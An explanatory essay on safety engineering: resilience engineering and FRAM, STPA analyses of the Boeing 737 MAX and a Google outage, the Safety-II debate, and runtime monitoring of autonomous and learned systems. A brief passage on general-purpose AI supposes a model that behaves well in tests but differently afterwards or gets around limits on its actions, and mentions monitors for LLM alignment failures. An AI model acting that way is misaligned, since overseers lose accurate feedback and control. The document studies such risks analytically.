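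### FRAM on a small example

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way of analysing how ordinary variations combine. The analyst lists the functions in a job, whether people or machines carry them out, and describes each one under six headings. In a hypothetical robotaxi service, one function is responding to a car's request for guidance at an unlit traffic light.

| Aspect | What it covers | In the example |
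|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | A question from a car |
| Output | What it produces | "Go" or "wait" |
| Precondition | What must hold beforehand | A working video link |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | A free assistant |
| Control | What guides it | The company's rules for crossing |
| Time | When it must happen | Before the traffic at the junction changes |

Next, the analyst asks how each output might vary, for instance by being late or imprecise, and traces the effects on the functions that depend on it. Suppose an answer takes 40 seconds instead of the usual 10. By then the traffic at the junction has changed, so the car sends another request. This occupies another assistant and delays the answer to the next car, which may also have to send a second request. If the same staff answer the emergency hotline, firefighters also have to wait.

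Small delays have reinforced each other without any function breaking down, which Hollnagel calls *functional resonance*. The loop closely resembles the retry storms in cloud services. The analyst then looks for ways to reduce the variation. An answer could stay valid until the car has crossed, provided the car can still stop for traffic by itself. The company could also give the hotline its own staff and watch the average answering time as an early sign of trouble.

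FRAM's results are qualitative. The diagram shows that a loop exists, but the analyst needs a calculation or a simulation to find out whether it will clear in a minute or stop half the fleet. The method can also miss important influences. Moorkamp and colleagues used it to study Dutch military expeditions and found that it could not deal with how the organisation's own design affected its ability to reduce uncertainty.

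### What the evidence can support

Most of the evidence comes from case studies, which Woods regards as key. These studies compare occasions when people managed to stretch a system with occasions when they could not. They make it plausible that people often prevent failures that the design would have allowed. They are weaker evidence for any particular remedy, because the analyst knows how each case ended and may see the same improvisation as resilience after a rescue but as rule-breaking after an accident.

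Researchers tried to test the theory of graceful extensibility on the Fyra V250, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels. It entered service five years late, in December 2012, and the operators withdrew it the following month, after ice had torn a plate off one train. The researchers divided the theory's ten proto-theorems into 24 smaller patterns and compared them with 176 items of evidence from reports, memos and videos. They found 21 of the patterns. This gives the theory only limited support, because they had chosen the case as an example of failed adaptation and had no successful project to compare it with. Many of the patterns, such as overoptimism and poor coordination, would appear in almost any account of a troubled project. The three missing patterns included the distinction between normal and extended capacity, and capacity for manoeuvre, which nobody in the case had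 measured or knew how to measure.

*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises Rayo and colleagues' reanalysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents involving automation. They found that automated systems could overrule a crew's attempts to recover and could hide faults in other automated systems. Sometimes one system compensated for another until the aircraft reached an unusual state from which recovery was even harder for the crew, which is decompensation in a machine. Crews played a central part in resolving these problems by switching automation off or changing its settings. The reanalysis shows that these problems occur, but it cannot show how often automation helps or harms because it did not include uneventful flights for comparison.

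Resilience is harder to measure directly. Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid uses a set of questions to rate an organisation on each of the four potentials, and managers can repeat it to see whether the balance between them is changing. Herrera reports Woods's argument that nobody can measure resilience itself before a surprise, only the potential for it. That is reasonable, but it means a high score is useful only if organisations with high scores later cope better. Herrera considers the available tools to be at an early stage. Rebound is easier to measure, because one can time the return to normal, but Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, find no agreed measure of recovery and call resilience poorly defined. They cite a 2018 review by Patriarca and colleagues that found similar shortcomings.

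None of these studies was a controlled trial, in which some organisations adopt a resilience programme and others carry on as before. Such a trial would be large but possible. If each organisation normally has one serious incident a year and the programme halves that rate, researchers would need to follow about 50 organisations in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would need more if the organisations differed widely. Accidents that happen once in decades would require an impractical number of organisations, so researchers would have to measure a substitute, such as performance in simulated emergencies.

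Critics also question the demands the field places on people. Bergström, van Winsen and Henriqson (2015), in *On the rationale of resilience in the domain of safety*, reviewed 61 journal papers and asked who was supposed to be resilient in each. Nineteen papers attributed resilience to front-line staff and 16 to teams or managers. Only 11 attributed it to the connections between levels of the organisation, where the field's theory places it, and 17 were unclear. These counts add up to more than 61, so a few papers were evidently counted twice. The review left out books and conference papers, where much of the field's work appears, so its figures may not represent the whole field.

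Bergström and colleagues worry that organisations will use the idea of resilience to shift their remaining risks onto individuals. One study of sea fishing held that the safest response to borderline weather was to stop, while the resilient response was to carry on and develop survival skills. A skipper who carries on may still drown, even with those skills. Bergström and colleagues also warn that "lack of resilience" can become another way to blame people after an accident, as "human error" did. Hollnagel and Fujita's account of the Fukushima nuclear disaster comes close to such blame when it describes experts as overconfident and complacent.

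Critics also say the field is not new. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist, argued that it adds little to the study of high-reliability organisations, in which researchers examined in the 1980s and 1990s how some hazardous operations avoid accidents. Even in the 2006 book, a chapter by Hale and Heijer questioned whether new terms were needed. Whether the advice works matters more to an operator than whether it is new, but if the ideas are older, the field's youth is a weaker excuse for the lack of controlled tests.

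### Machines, operators and brittle autonomy

Woods has argued since 1987 that autonomous systems are brittle in complicated, risky settings. He says developers keep expecting the next advance in AI or control theory to remove the problem. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, a lecture to control engineers, he argues that systems are more brittle than their owners realise but fail less often than they otherwise would, because people step in to handle what the systems cannot. If so, a good operating record results from both the machine and the people who work with it, and a company that removes the people cannot assume the record will continue.

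His explanation goes back to a warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950. A literal-minded machine acts correctly according to its model of the world, but it cannot detect when the world differs from that model. The Phoenix cars that entered closed ramps behaved somewhat like this, driving as if the ramps were still open.

Builders of autonomous systems reply that their machines already handle most surprises. Waymo (2024) says that the car stays in control while it waits for remote advice, and that it resolves the vast majority of difficult situations without any. Waymo (2023) says that its staff evaluate each such scenario, and that a single software update can sometimes solve what was a challenge two weeks earlier. This is an advantage over human drivers, who mostly have to learn from their own mistakes, because an update can improve every car in the fleet.

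The reply is good evidence of robustness and learning, but it does not fully answer Woods. A fleet can rely on handling the vast majority of situations alone when the rest are spread out over time. In the blackout they arrived together, and a small share of the fleet's decisions overwhelmed the people supporting it. The learning also happens largely within the company, where engineers decide which events matter and what to change.

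A machine can have some of these abilities. It can respond and monitor within the limits of its sensors and software, and it can track its remaining capacity. Woods has worked with control engineers on flight automation that adapts before it reaches saturation. Self-adaptive software, which changes its own configuration while running, extends this approach. The theory doesn't rule out a machine that improvises well, since the limits it describes apply to people too. But a more capable machine would still have finite resources, and cars that run the same software may all need help at the same moment.

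The operator must still decide such things as how many assistants to keep in reserve, when to suspend a service and whom to call for help. After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives agreed with city officials that the company had relied too much on firefighters and police to move its cars. The representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote assistants to cars, so outsiders cannot work out how large a surge the service could now absorb. San Francisco has asked state regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test them in joint exercises with the city.

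## Safety as a control problem: the systems-theory alternative

Nancy Leveson wants engineers to work out which interactions in a system could lead to harm and design controls that prevent them. She does not think they can make a complex system safe by making each part more reliable, and she does not want to rely on people improvising when the system meets something unforeseen. She would treat the emergency plans that San Francisco wants from robotaxi companies as part of the system's design, along with the brakes.

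Unlike Rushby, Leveson calls safety emergent no matter how well engineers understand the parts, because it depends on how the parts interact and where people use them. In her 2026 restatement of *Safety III*, she gives the example of a gun. It fires as reliably in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but firing it is safe only in the desert.

### Control loops and process models

Leveson calls her theory of accidents STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a *controller* (a person, program or organisation) acts on a process and receives feedback about it. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss, USENIX, 2024) lists four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state.

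A thermostat has all four. Its goal might be 20 degrees, it acts by switching a boiler on and off, and it observes the room through a thermometer. Its model is the assumption that the thermometer shows the room's temperature. If someone puts a hot lamp beside the thermometer, the heating stays off while the room gets cold. The thermostat's *process model* no longer matches the room, even though no part has failed.

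Large systems have controllers at several levels. Pilots control an aircraft, an airline controls its pilots through training and procedures, and a regulator controls airlines and manufacturers through rules. Each level needs feedback from the one below. An accident means this structure did not enforce a *safety constraint*, which is a limit on behaviour, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. The cause may be a broken part, but it may also be a late command, missing feedback or a wrong process model.

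In a 2013 mailing-list post, *Sorry about message just sent*, Leveson answered a critic who objected that she was redefining causation, a concept the critic said had served science well for centuries. The objection has some force, since "A second thermometer would have kept the room warm" is an ordinary statement about a cause. STAMP can still be useful if it leads analysts to look for causes they would otherwise overlook.

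### STPA on the Boeing 737 MAX

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis based on STAMP. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Find the control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each of them might happen.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a good example. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. Too high an angle makes the wing stall. Boeing therefore added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It activated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when an angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading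 stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, describes the flight data. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

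The losses are deaths and the destruction of the aircraft. One hazard is that the wing stalls, and another is that the pilots cannot keep the aircraft on a safe flight path. The second hazard leads to the constraint that automation must never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract.

**Control structure.** A simplified version has five controllers.

| Controller | How it exerts control | Feedback it needs |
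|---|---|---|
| Regulator (FAA) | Certification rules | Safety assessments, incident reports |
| Boeing | Design, manuals, training requirements | Simulator tests, reports from airlines |
| Airline | Procedures, maintenance | Pilots' log entries, test results |
| Pilots | Control column, trim switches, cut-out switches | Instruments, alerts, forces on the column |
| MCAS | Movement of the stabiliser | Angle of attack |

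**Unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The cut-out switches in the last column disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser.

| Type | MCAS pushes the nose down | Pilots use the cut-out switches |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The angle really is too high and MCAS does nothing | MCAS keeps acting and the pilots leave the motor connected |
| Harmful when given | The angle is normal but the reading is high | The pilots disconnect a motor they need to raise the nose |
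| Wrong time or order | MCAS acts again just after the pilots have corrected it | The pilots disconnect the motor before levelling the aircraft |
| Too long or too short | MCAS continues until the pilots cannot hold the nose up | The pilots reconnect the motor while the sensor is still wrong |

The Ethiopian crew's actions fit the last two rows of the pilots' column. They apparently used the cut-out switches, as Boeing's procedure required, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed electric trim working again, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

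**Causes.** The last step is to ask why a controller would act this way. For MCAS, the answer begins with a component failure. KNKT's official report on the Lion Air crash, *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), found that the faulty sensor was the only source of data for MCAS. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), and nobody noticed when it was installed. MCAS then responded to the false reading as its designers intended.

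The other causes were not component failures. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, so their process model of the aircraft left it out. The false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The alerts about differing readings were accurate, but none of the warnings indicated that software was moving the stabiliser.

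Boeing's process model of its pilots was wrong too. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and counteract it at once. Its engineers tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the false sensor reading, so the test pilots never faced the other alerts it would have triggered. On this basis Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". In 2016 it revised MCAS for low-speed flight, repeated the simulator assessment and kept the same class. The regulator approved an assessment that rested on these assumptions.

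Each cause suggests a design requirement, and Boeing's later changes match several of them. MCAS now compares both sensors, and pilots can always override it with the control column (Creedy, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, 2019).

Anyone who knows how the aircraft crashed can fill in these tables. Before the crashes, STPA would have led an analyst to ask what the pilots would see and hear if MCAS acted on a false reading, but it could not have guaranteed a good answer. An analyst who shared Boeing's confidence in the pilots might have written the scenario down and then dismissed it.

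### What a component-by-component analysis would find

The usual older method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Shefa and Topcu (2025) set out its steps in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*. Analysts list the ways each component can fail, trace the effects, and score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They then multiply the three scores to rank the risks.

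An FMEA of the 737 MAX would very probably have included "angle-of-attack sensor reads too high". If analysts expected pilots to notice and correct the effect, they might have scored it 4 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 2 for detection, which multiply to 24. If they expected confused pilots and a crash, they might have scored it 10, 3 and 8, which multiply to 240. The sensor is equally likely to fail in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes from what the analysts assumed about the pilots.

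FMEA could therefore have exposed the reliance on one sensor, if its assumptions about the pilots had been realistic. It is less likely to have revealed that MCAS would repeat its command every time the pilots corrected it, because MCAS was working as designed. The missing training was not a component failure either. Shefa and Topcu conclude that FMEA is poorly suited to unforeseen interactions, but they favour a method that simulates how failures spread and did not test STPA. Their paper therefore supports Leveson's criticism of FMEA more than her alternative.

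### Comparisons and their weaknesses

In the slides for the talk *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) calls systems-based methods more powerful than traditional ones and "orders of magnitude less expensive". She has often cited Vincent Balgos's 2012 MIT thesis on a blood gas analyser that had already been the subject of a serious recall. A team had spent months on an FMEA and found about 75 scenarios. Balgos, who was still learning STPA, found 175 in two weeks, including nine that could have led to the problem behind the recall.

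The difference is impressive, but it comes from one analyst studying one device that had already been recalled. The number of scenarios is also a poor measure, because an analyst can split one scenario into five without making anyone safer. The *STPA Handbook* reports that in several evaluations STPA found everything the older methods did and more. In some of these, there had been a real accident that the analysts had not been told about, and only STPA revealed its cause. That is stronger evidence because hindsight had less influence, though the handbook was written by people who helped to develop the method.

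Other researchers have found smaller advantages. In a 2015 controlled experiment, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to three systems, including train doors and anti-lock brakes. STPA produced more software safety requirements but took the students longer, which contradicts the claim that it takes less effort, at least for novices. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and reported in 2019 that the two methods gave similar results. None of these studies measured whether systems analysed with STPA later had fewer accidents.

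Leveson cites SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme to prevent flooding in submarines, as evidence about accidents. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine in peacetime every two or three years. In the next 57 years it lost no submarine that was in the programme. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 20, so chance can't explain the change. But submarines and their crews changed in many other ways over those decades, and SUBSAFE predates STPA. The record is better evidence for strict control of a known hazard, with audits and training, than for any particular way of finding hazards.

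### Google's quota outage

Google uses STPA on software that has few mechanical parts that can break. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe one example, a program called the quota rightsizer. Google gives many of its internal services a quota of computing resources, and the rightsizer lowers the quota of any service that consistently underuses it.

Lowering a quota is unsafe if the service needs more than the new amount. In STPA, the analyst looks for possible causes in four places: the rightsizer's behaviour, the feedback it receives, the path its command takes, and the quota system that carries out the command. Engineers had paid close attention to how the rightsizer calculated new quotas. They understood the feedback less well, although it came from several data collectors and some complicated arithmetic.

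In 2021 the rightsizer received incorrect figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system waited several weeks before making the change so that somebody could intervene, but it notified nobody of the pending cut. When the quota fell, a significant outage followed. In STAMP's terms, the system had been in a hazardous state for weeks, and Google had time to prevent the loss but no feedback showing that it needed to act.

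Google has since analysed some of its most complex systems with STPA. In a report published by USENIX, its engineers say that each analysis took weeks of an engineer's time and that together the analyses revealed hundreds of scenarios, which Google could fix before they caused outages. Google staff were still teaching the method in March 2026, in Thomas, Klein and Holthaus's *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (2026). Google's experience shows that STPA is practical for large software systems, but not how much better it is than the alternatives, because Google has not said how many of those scenarios would have led to an outage or how many an ordinary design review would have found.

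### The quarrel over Safety-II

Leveson's harshest criticism is of Hollnagel's Safety-II, which defines safety as things going right. In *Safety III* she calls it "a giant step backward". She first argues that Safety-I, Hollnagel's name for existing practice, is a straw man. Hollnagel wrote that accident analysis and risk assessment assume designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. Leveson replies that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed this. She adds that engineers constantly talk about "unknown unknowns", and that they would have no reason to assess the remaining risk if they thought they had prevented everything.

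She also finds "goes right" too vague to guide anyone. When an airline's passengers enjoy their flights more, more is going right, but its planes are no less likely to crash. She wants systems to be resilient, but thinks engineers must build resilience into the whole system. In her view, Safety-II makes front-line operators responsible for nearly all of it, though they control only a small part of the system.

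Hollnagel does not seem to have published a point-by-point reply to Leveson, but his defenders have some answers. Safety Differently's *What Safety-II Isn't*, written before her attack, describes Safety-I and Safety-II as labels for comparing two ways of thinking. On that reading, Safety-I need not describe any particular engineer. This is a partial defence at best, since Hollnagel also made claims about what engineers believe, and those need evidence. Leveson herself notes that he recommends keeping existing methods alongside Safety-II, so he is not proposing to abandon hazard analysis.

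Leveson's own account also partly supports Hollnagel. She concedes that workplace safety comes closest to Safety-I. In her table of current practice, she describes engineers as explaining accidents by linear chains of failures and looking for a root cause, which is close to Hollnagel's description. Her complaint about front-line operators applies poorly to Woods, whose theory is about networks of teams and organisations.

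Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, observes that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the label "Safety-I", so the debate in effect has only one side. He also reports the objection that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I once someone defines success. If success means that nobody suffers an unacceptable loss, the two definitions do largely coincide. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, finds that both camps say too little about risk. STPA shares this gap, since it can produce hundreds of scenarios without showing which are likely.

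Much of the disagreement comes from unclear terms. Both sides accept that designers will miss things, that organisations should learn from operation, and that people need room to adapt. According to Surfing Complexity, they still differ over depending on human adaptation. Leveson considers this dangerous and a sign that the designers have not done their job, while resilience engineers consider it inevitable.

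The Lion Air aircraft's previous flight shows the difference between resilience engineering and the systems-theory approach. The same sensor fault made MCAS push the nose down, but that crew worked out that the stabiliser was moving by itself, used the cut-out switches and flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. A resilience engineer could say that the crew kept the flight safe when the design did not, and that the airline should have studied how they did it. Leveson could say that the aircraft had been in a hazardous state and that the design should never have relied on the crew to recover from it. Both would want the airline to investigate before the next flight. But KNKT found that the crew's report of the defects was incomplete and nobody fixed the problem.

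The practical disagreement is therefore about whether a company should put its money and attention into finding hazardous interactions or into spare capacity for the ones it will miss. Leveson has the better case where designers can list the hazards and have time to remove them, as Boeing did. Her case is weaker where the environment keeps changing, because a control structure can enforce only the constraints that somebody has thought of.

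### General-purpose AI

Several system-safety researchers have applied this view to general-purpose AI models. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that the International AI Safety Report, a survey of risks by 96 experts, wrongly equates a model's reliability with safety. A reliable model can still be dangerous, as when a government uses accurate face recognition to persecute a minority. A system can also be safe even if it includes an unreliable model. For example, weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but pilots can still fly safely because they receive updates and know how to respond to sudden changes.

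Dobbe also draws on Leveson's *curse of flexibility*. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can do, but software has few physical limits, so developers keep adding functions and patching the problems that follow. Eventually the limit is what people can understand. The worst problems arise when nobody knows what the software should do, or even what it should not do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case, because its developers cannot fully explain how it works and they sell it for uses they have not specified. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that many safety-critical tasks need simpler, specialised models.

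*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws similar lessons from past disasters. It classes benchmark scores and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers want) as properties of a component. These are necessary but do not establish that a hospital or bank using the model is safe. In the paper's Boeing example, the company argued to regulators that a similar system had worked well in a military tanker, but the 737 MAX differed in important ways. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts, traceable decisions and rewards for people who raise awkward doubts. They also reject questions about risk "from AI" itself, which they think distract from how people and organisations use it.

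Critics could answer that Dobbe's weather example undermines his conclusion. If a safe system can include an unreliable forecast, it can also include an unreliable general-purpose model, as long as other controls catch the model's mistakes. Hospitals already depend on people, who are also general-purpose and hard to understand, and manage them through training, checks and limits on what each may do. Dobbe's argument shows that nobody can certify a model as safe for every use, but it doesn't show that no use is safe.

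They could also defend work on the model itself. Thousands of products may use the same model, so one correction to it can remove a hazard that each company would otherwise have to control separately. Aviation regulators similarly certify engines as well as whole aircraft.

The refusal to consider risk from AI itself is harder to defend, even within STAMP. An AI system that plans and acts is a controller with something like a goal and a process model, and STPA requires the analyst to ask how a controller's own behaviour could be unsafe. If a model behaves well during tests but differently afterwards, or gets around the limits on its actions, the organisation's feedback about it is wrong. Better management can help detect this, but the analyst still has to study the model to know what to look for.

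## Runtime monitoring: detecting that the system has left its assumptions

The thermostat with a hot lamp beside its thermometer had no way to check its reading. With a second thermometer across the room, a program could compare the two readings and raise an alarm when they differed by more than three degrees. Such a program is a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks during operation whether a required property or a design assumption still holds.

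### Four kinds of check

A driverless car might have monitors like these:

| What it checks | Signal | Decision rule | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required property | Distance to the vehicle ahead | Alarm if the gap is too short for the current speeds | The sensors do not detect the vehicle |
| A design assumption | Estimate of snowfall | Alarm if the snow is heavier than the car was designed for | Black ice, if nobody listed it as a condition |
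| The health of components | Readings from two speed sensors | Alarm if they disagree | Both sensors are wrong in the same way |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Brightness and other properties of the camera image | Alarm if the image is more extreme than 99% of the training images | The software misreads an ordinary-looking image |

The required distance can come from traffic law. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the safe-distance rule in Germany's road traffic regulations and calculates the distance from both vehicles' speeds and the following car's reaction time.

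Monitoring an assumption takes several steps, and each can fail. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) examines automated trucks driving between depots. To show that a truck is safe when it leaves its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed for), engineers must show that it measures those conditions correctly, recognises when it is outside them, and carries out a manoeuvre that minimises the risk. The paper suggests monitoring the snowfall detector itself by tracking how often it misses snow.

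On the 737 MAX, a health check that compared the two angle-of-attack sensors would have caught the false reading, but not the design flaws in MCAS. Detection is also useless without a suitable response. Ariane 5's inertial units detected their overflow and responded by shutting down.

Developers often rely on simple checks. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a survey of 34 practitioners on how they monitored their systems. The most common answer was checking that variables stayed within a set range (29%), followed by checking requirements (21%).

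### Checking a driving rule

In *runtime verification*, engineers write a requirement in a formal language, and a tool turns it into a monitor. The language is usually a temporal logic, which can express when things must happen. A rule about school buses could look like this:

G (bus → F[0,3] speed ≤ 0.5)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0,3] means "at some moment in the next three seconds". In words, whenever a school bus with flashing red lights is ahead, the car must slow to half a metre a second or less within three seconds. Suppose the monitor receives these readings:

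| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus ahead? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Speed (metres a second) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Verdict so far | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | violated |

At second 0 there is no bus, so the rule requires nothing. The bus appears at second 1, which sets a deadline of second 4. The monitor cannot report a violation at second 2 or 3, because the car might still stop in time. At second 4 the lowest speed so far is 2 metres a second, so the car has broken the rule. The monitor can also report the margin, 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 metres a second. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a tool that calculates this margin, which is positive when a system meets its requirement and negative when it does not.

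The tool handles the delay by rewriting a rule about the future as one about the past. For example, if a bus was ahead three seconds ago, the car must have slowed enough at some point since. The verdict is correct but may come when the car is already passing the bus. An engineer could add an earlier rule, such as requiring the car to start braking within one second, or have the monitor predict violations. *ProbGuard* (2025) predicts them by using a probabilistic model of how driving situations develop to estimate the chance that the car will break a rule.

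*SENTIL* (2026) describes a probabilistic rule that allowed a car at most a 1% chance of collision in the next ten seconds. At a crowded junction, the car was within its limit for sideways error, but uncertainty about where pedestrians would walk put the chance of collision at 6%. The car slowed down and left more room, which brought the risk back within the rule's limit in 1.8 seconds. Such checks need little computing power. On a real vehicle, a Raspberry Pi 4 (a small, cheap computer) checked 60 requirements 85 times a second throughout a two-hour drive without missing a deadline.

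A verdict that the car has satisfied a rule can still be misleading. If the car's software misclassifies the school bus as a lorry, "bus" is never true, and the car satisfies the rule even as it drives past. A car that never meets a school bus also satisfies the rule. Yamaguchi and colleagues' tool can distinguish a correct response from a case where no response was required, but it cannot correct a misclassification.

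### What a finite record cannot settle

A monitor has only a record of what the system has done so far, but many requirements concern everything the system will ever do. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study a logic that deals with this by allowing three answers: "true" if every possible continuation of the record satisfies the requirement, "false" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise.

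A single violation makes the school bus rule false forever, but no finite number of correct stops can make it true. "The car eventually returns to its depot" becomes true after one return, but no absence can make it false, because the car might still come back. Some requirements can never get either verdict. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. Any finite record of its flight is compatible with both success and failure. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) calls a record "ugly" if no verdict can ever come after it.

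Adding a deadline usually solves the problem. A monitor needs at most 12 hours to determine whether "the car returns to its depot within 12 hours" is true. Engineers have to choose the deadline, and a poor choice produces either false alarms or late ones.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Learned components have no full specification to check their output against, and engineers rarely know the right answer while the system is running. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and articles, explains that operators therefore use changes in the data as a substitute for measuring accuracy. They assume that a model is more likely to be wrong about inputs unlike those it learned from, although it can handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

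Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested how much this matters, using software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the design limits. Another compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, detail and number of edges with the training images. A third looked for unusual patterns inside the model after it had processed the image. The test used 2,212 synthetic images, and the software made an error on about 20% of them. Per 1,000 images, the results were:

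| Monitor | Errors caught, of 202 | Correct results rejected, of 798 | Errors caught by rejecting as many images at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design limits | 46 | 159 | 41 |
| Unfamiliar images | 41 | 150 | 39 |
| Patterns inside the model | 40 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 82 |

The last column is not in the paper but follows from its figures. On these images, the first two monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors, while the one that examined the model itself was nearly twice as good as chance. This comparison is a little unfair to the first two, because they are meant to reject conditions the model was not designed or trained for, whether or not it copes. When the researchers blurred the images heavily, the unfamiliar-image monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good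 results for safety-critical use.

Training a monitor to predict the errors that matter works better than detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts when a detector will miss a person. It compares the detector's internal representation of an image with that of a general-purpose vision model, and raises an alarm if the two do not match. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs. With a threshold set to reject 5% of the safe images, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to about 65%. Another part of the system would still have to deal with the people in the rejected images.

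The new monitor was weakest on unusual material such as sketches, paintings and bad-weather scenes, where warnings may matter most. There it averaged 34.2%, and its advantage over the best of the three standard methods (32.8%) nearly disappeared. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, warns that results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose.

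*FailBench* (2026) tested 13 failure detectors for robot arms on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, partly because earlier benchmarks often covered one robot doing one kind of task. Staged failures can contain visible traces of the staging, and a detector can score well by recognising those traces instead of the failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) found that one signal worked well when a robot made jerky movements, while another was better when it kept repeating a failed action. Because failures take different forms, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a quick check for erratic movement with a slower one for lack of progress.

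Combining methods can also help with language models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested monitors on kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from their training data. A small monitor combined with unfamiliar-input detection did better than a monitor 20 times larger that lacked it.

### Why most alarms are false

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor that caught 99% of a robot's failures and raised false alarms on 3% of its successes. The test included 77 failures and 88 successes, so about 97% of the alarms were real. If the robot failed once in 1,000 attempts, the same monitor would raise about 30 false alarms for every real one.

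The imbalance is worse in driving, where hazards are rarer. Suppose one decision in 100,000 is hazardous, and a monitor catches 99% of hazards with false alarms on 0.1% of safe decisions. Over 10 million decisions, the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 hazards and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Catching the last hazard would hardly change that share. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000 safe decisions.

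Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hazards. If a stricter threshold cut false alarms to 0.01% and the catch rate to 80%, about 7% of alarms would be real, but the monitor would miss 20 hazards instead of one. The right threshold depends on what the system does when an alarm sounds. When 1% of alarms are real, responding is worthwhile if missing a hazard does more than about 99 times as much harm as responding needlessly. Easing off the accelerator probably meets that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway may not, because it can cause a crash. Engineers can therefore set a lower threshold for gentle responses than for drastic ones. An automatic response to a false alarm can do damage, as when AWS's health checks removed working machines from service in October 2025.

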